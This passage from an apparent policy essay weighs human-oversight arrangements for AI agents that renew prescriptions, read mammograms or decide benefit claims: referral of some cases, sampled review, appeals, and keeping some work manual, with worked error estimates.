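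Doctronic's agent works the same way, since it approves some renewals and refers the rest to a physician. Yet this arrangement protects patients less than benefit claimants. When software wrongly grants a benefit, the government bears most of the cost, but when it wrongly renews a drug, the patient bears most of the harm. Patients also bear most of the harm when software that only clears mammograms clears one wrongly. Before adopting this arrangement, an organisation should therefore ask who would be harmed by a wrong approval.

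Checking a sample takes much less work than checking everything, but it mainly measures how common errors are and prevents few. Suppose an agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 3% are inappropriate, roughly the share that neither of Doctronic's reviewers accepted. A 5% sample will contain one or two of the 30 bad renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously dangerous, the sample will catch one about every 20 months. Sampling is reasonable for drugs that rarely do serious harm. For riskier drugs, physicians should keep checking every renewal, or at least those for patients who take several medicines.

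A right to appeal to a person helps people who are refused benefits more than patients harmed by a wrong approval. A patient whose renewed drug is slowly damaging their kidneys doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and neither does a woman whose cancer was missed. An appeal also gives the benefits claimant the hearing that several of the objections of principle require, provided that the official can change the decision and the claimant doesn't have to live without money while waiting.

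Finally, an organisation can keep some cases manual so that its staff stay in practice. HAIF calls for teams to schedule work without AI for any type of task at Tier 2 or above, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that delegators make preserving human skill one of their goals. Keeping cases manual can make results worse, however. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women for breast cancer, and two radiologists read 5% of the mammograms without AI. At MASAI's rates, about 40 of those 5,000 women would have cancer, and the radiologists would find about three fewer cancers than they would with AI.

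Three delayed diagnoses are a serious harm to accept for the sake of practice, and the programme can avoid them. The radiologists can record their own reading of those scans first, then look at the AI's marks before deciding whom to recall. That keeps them in practice, and the AI can still catch the cancers they miss.
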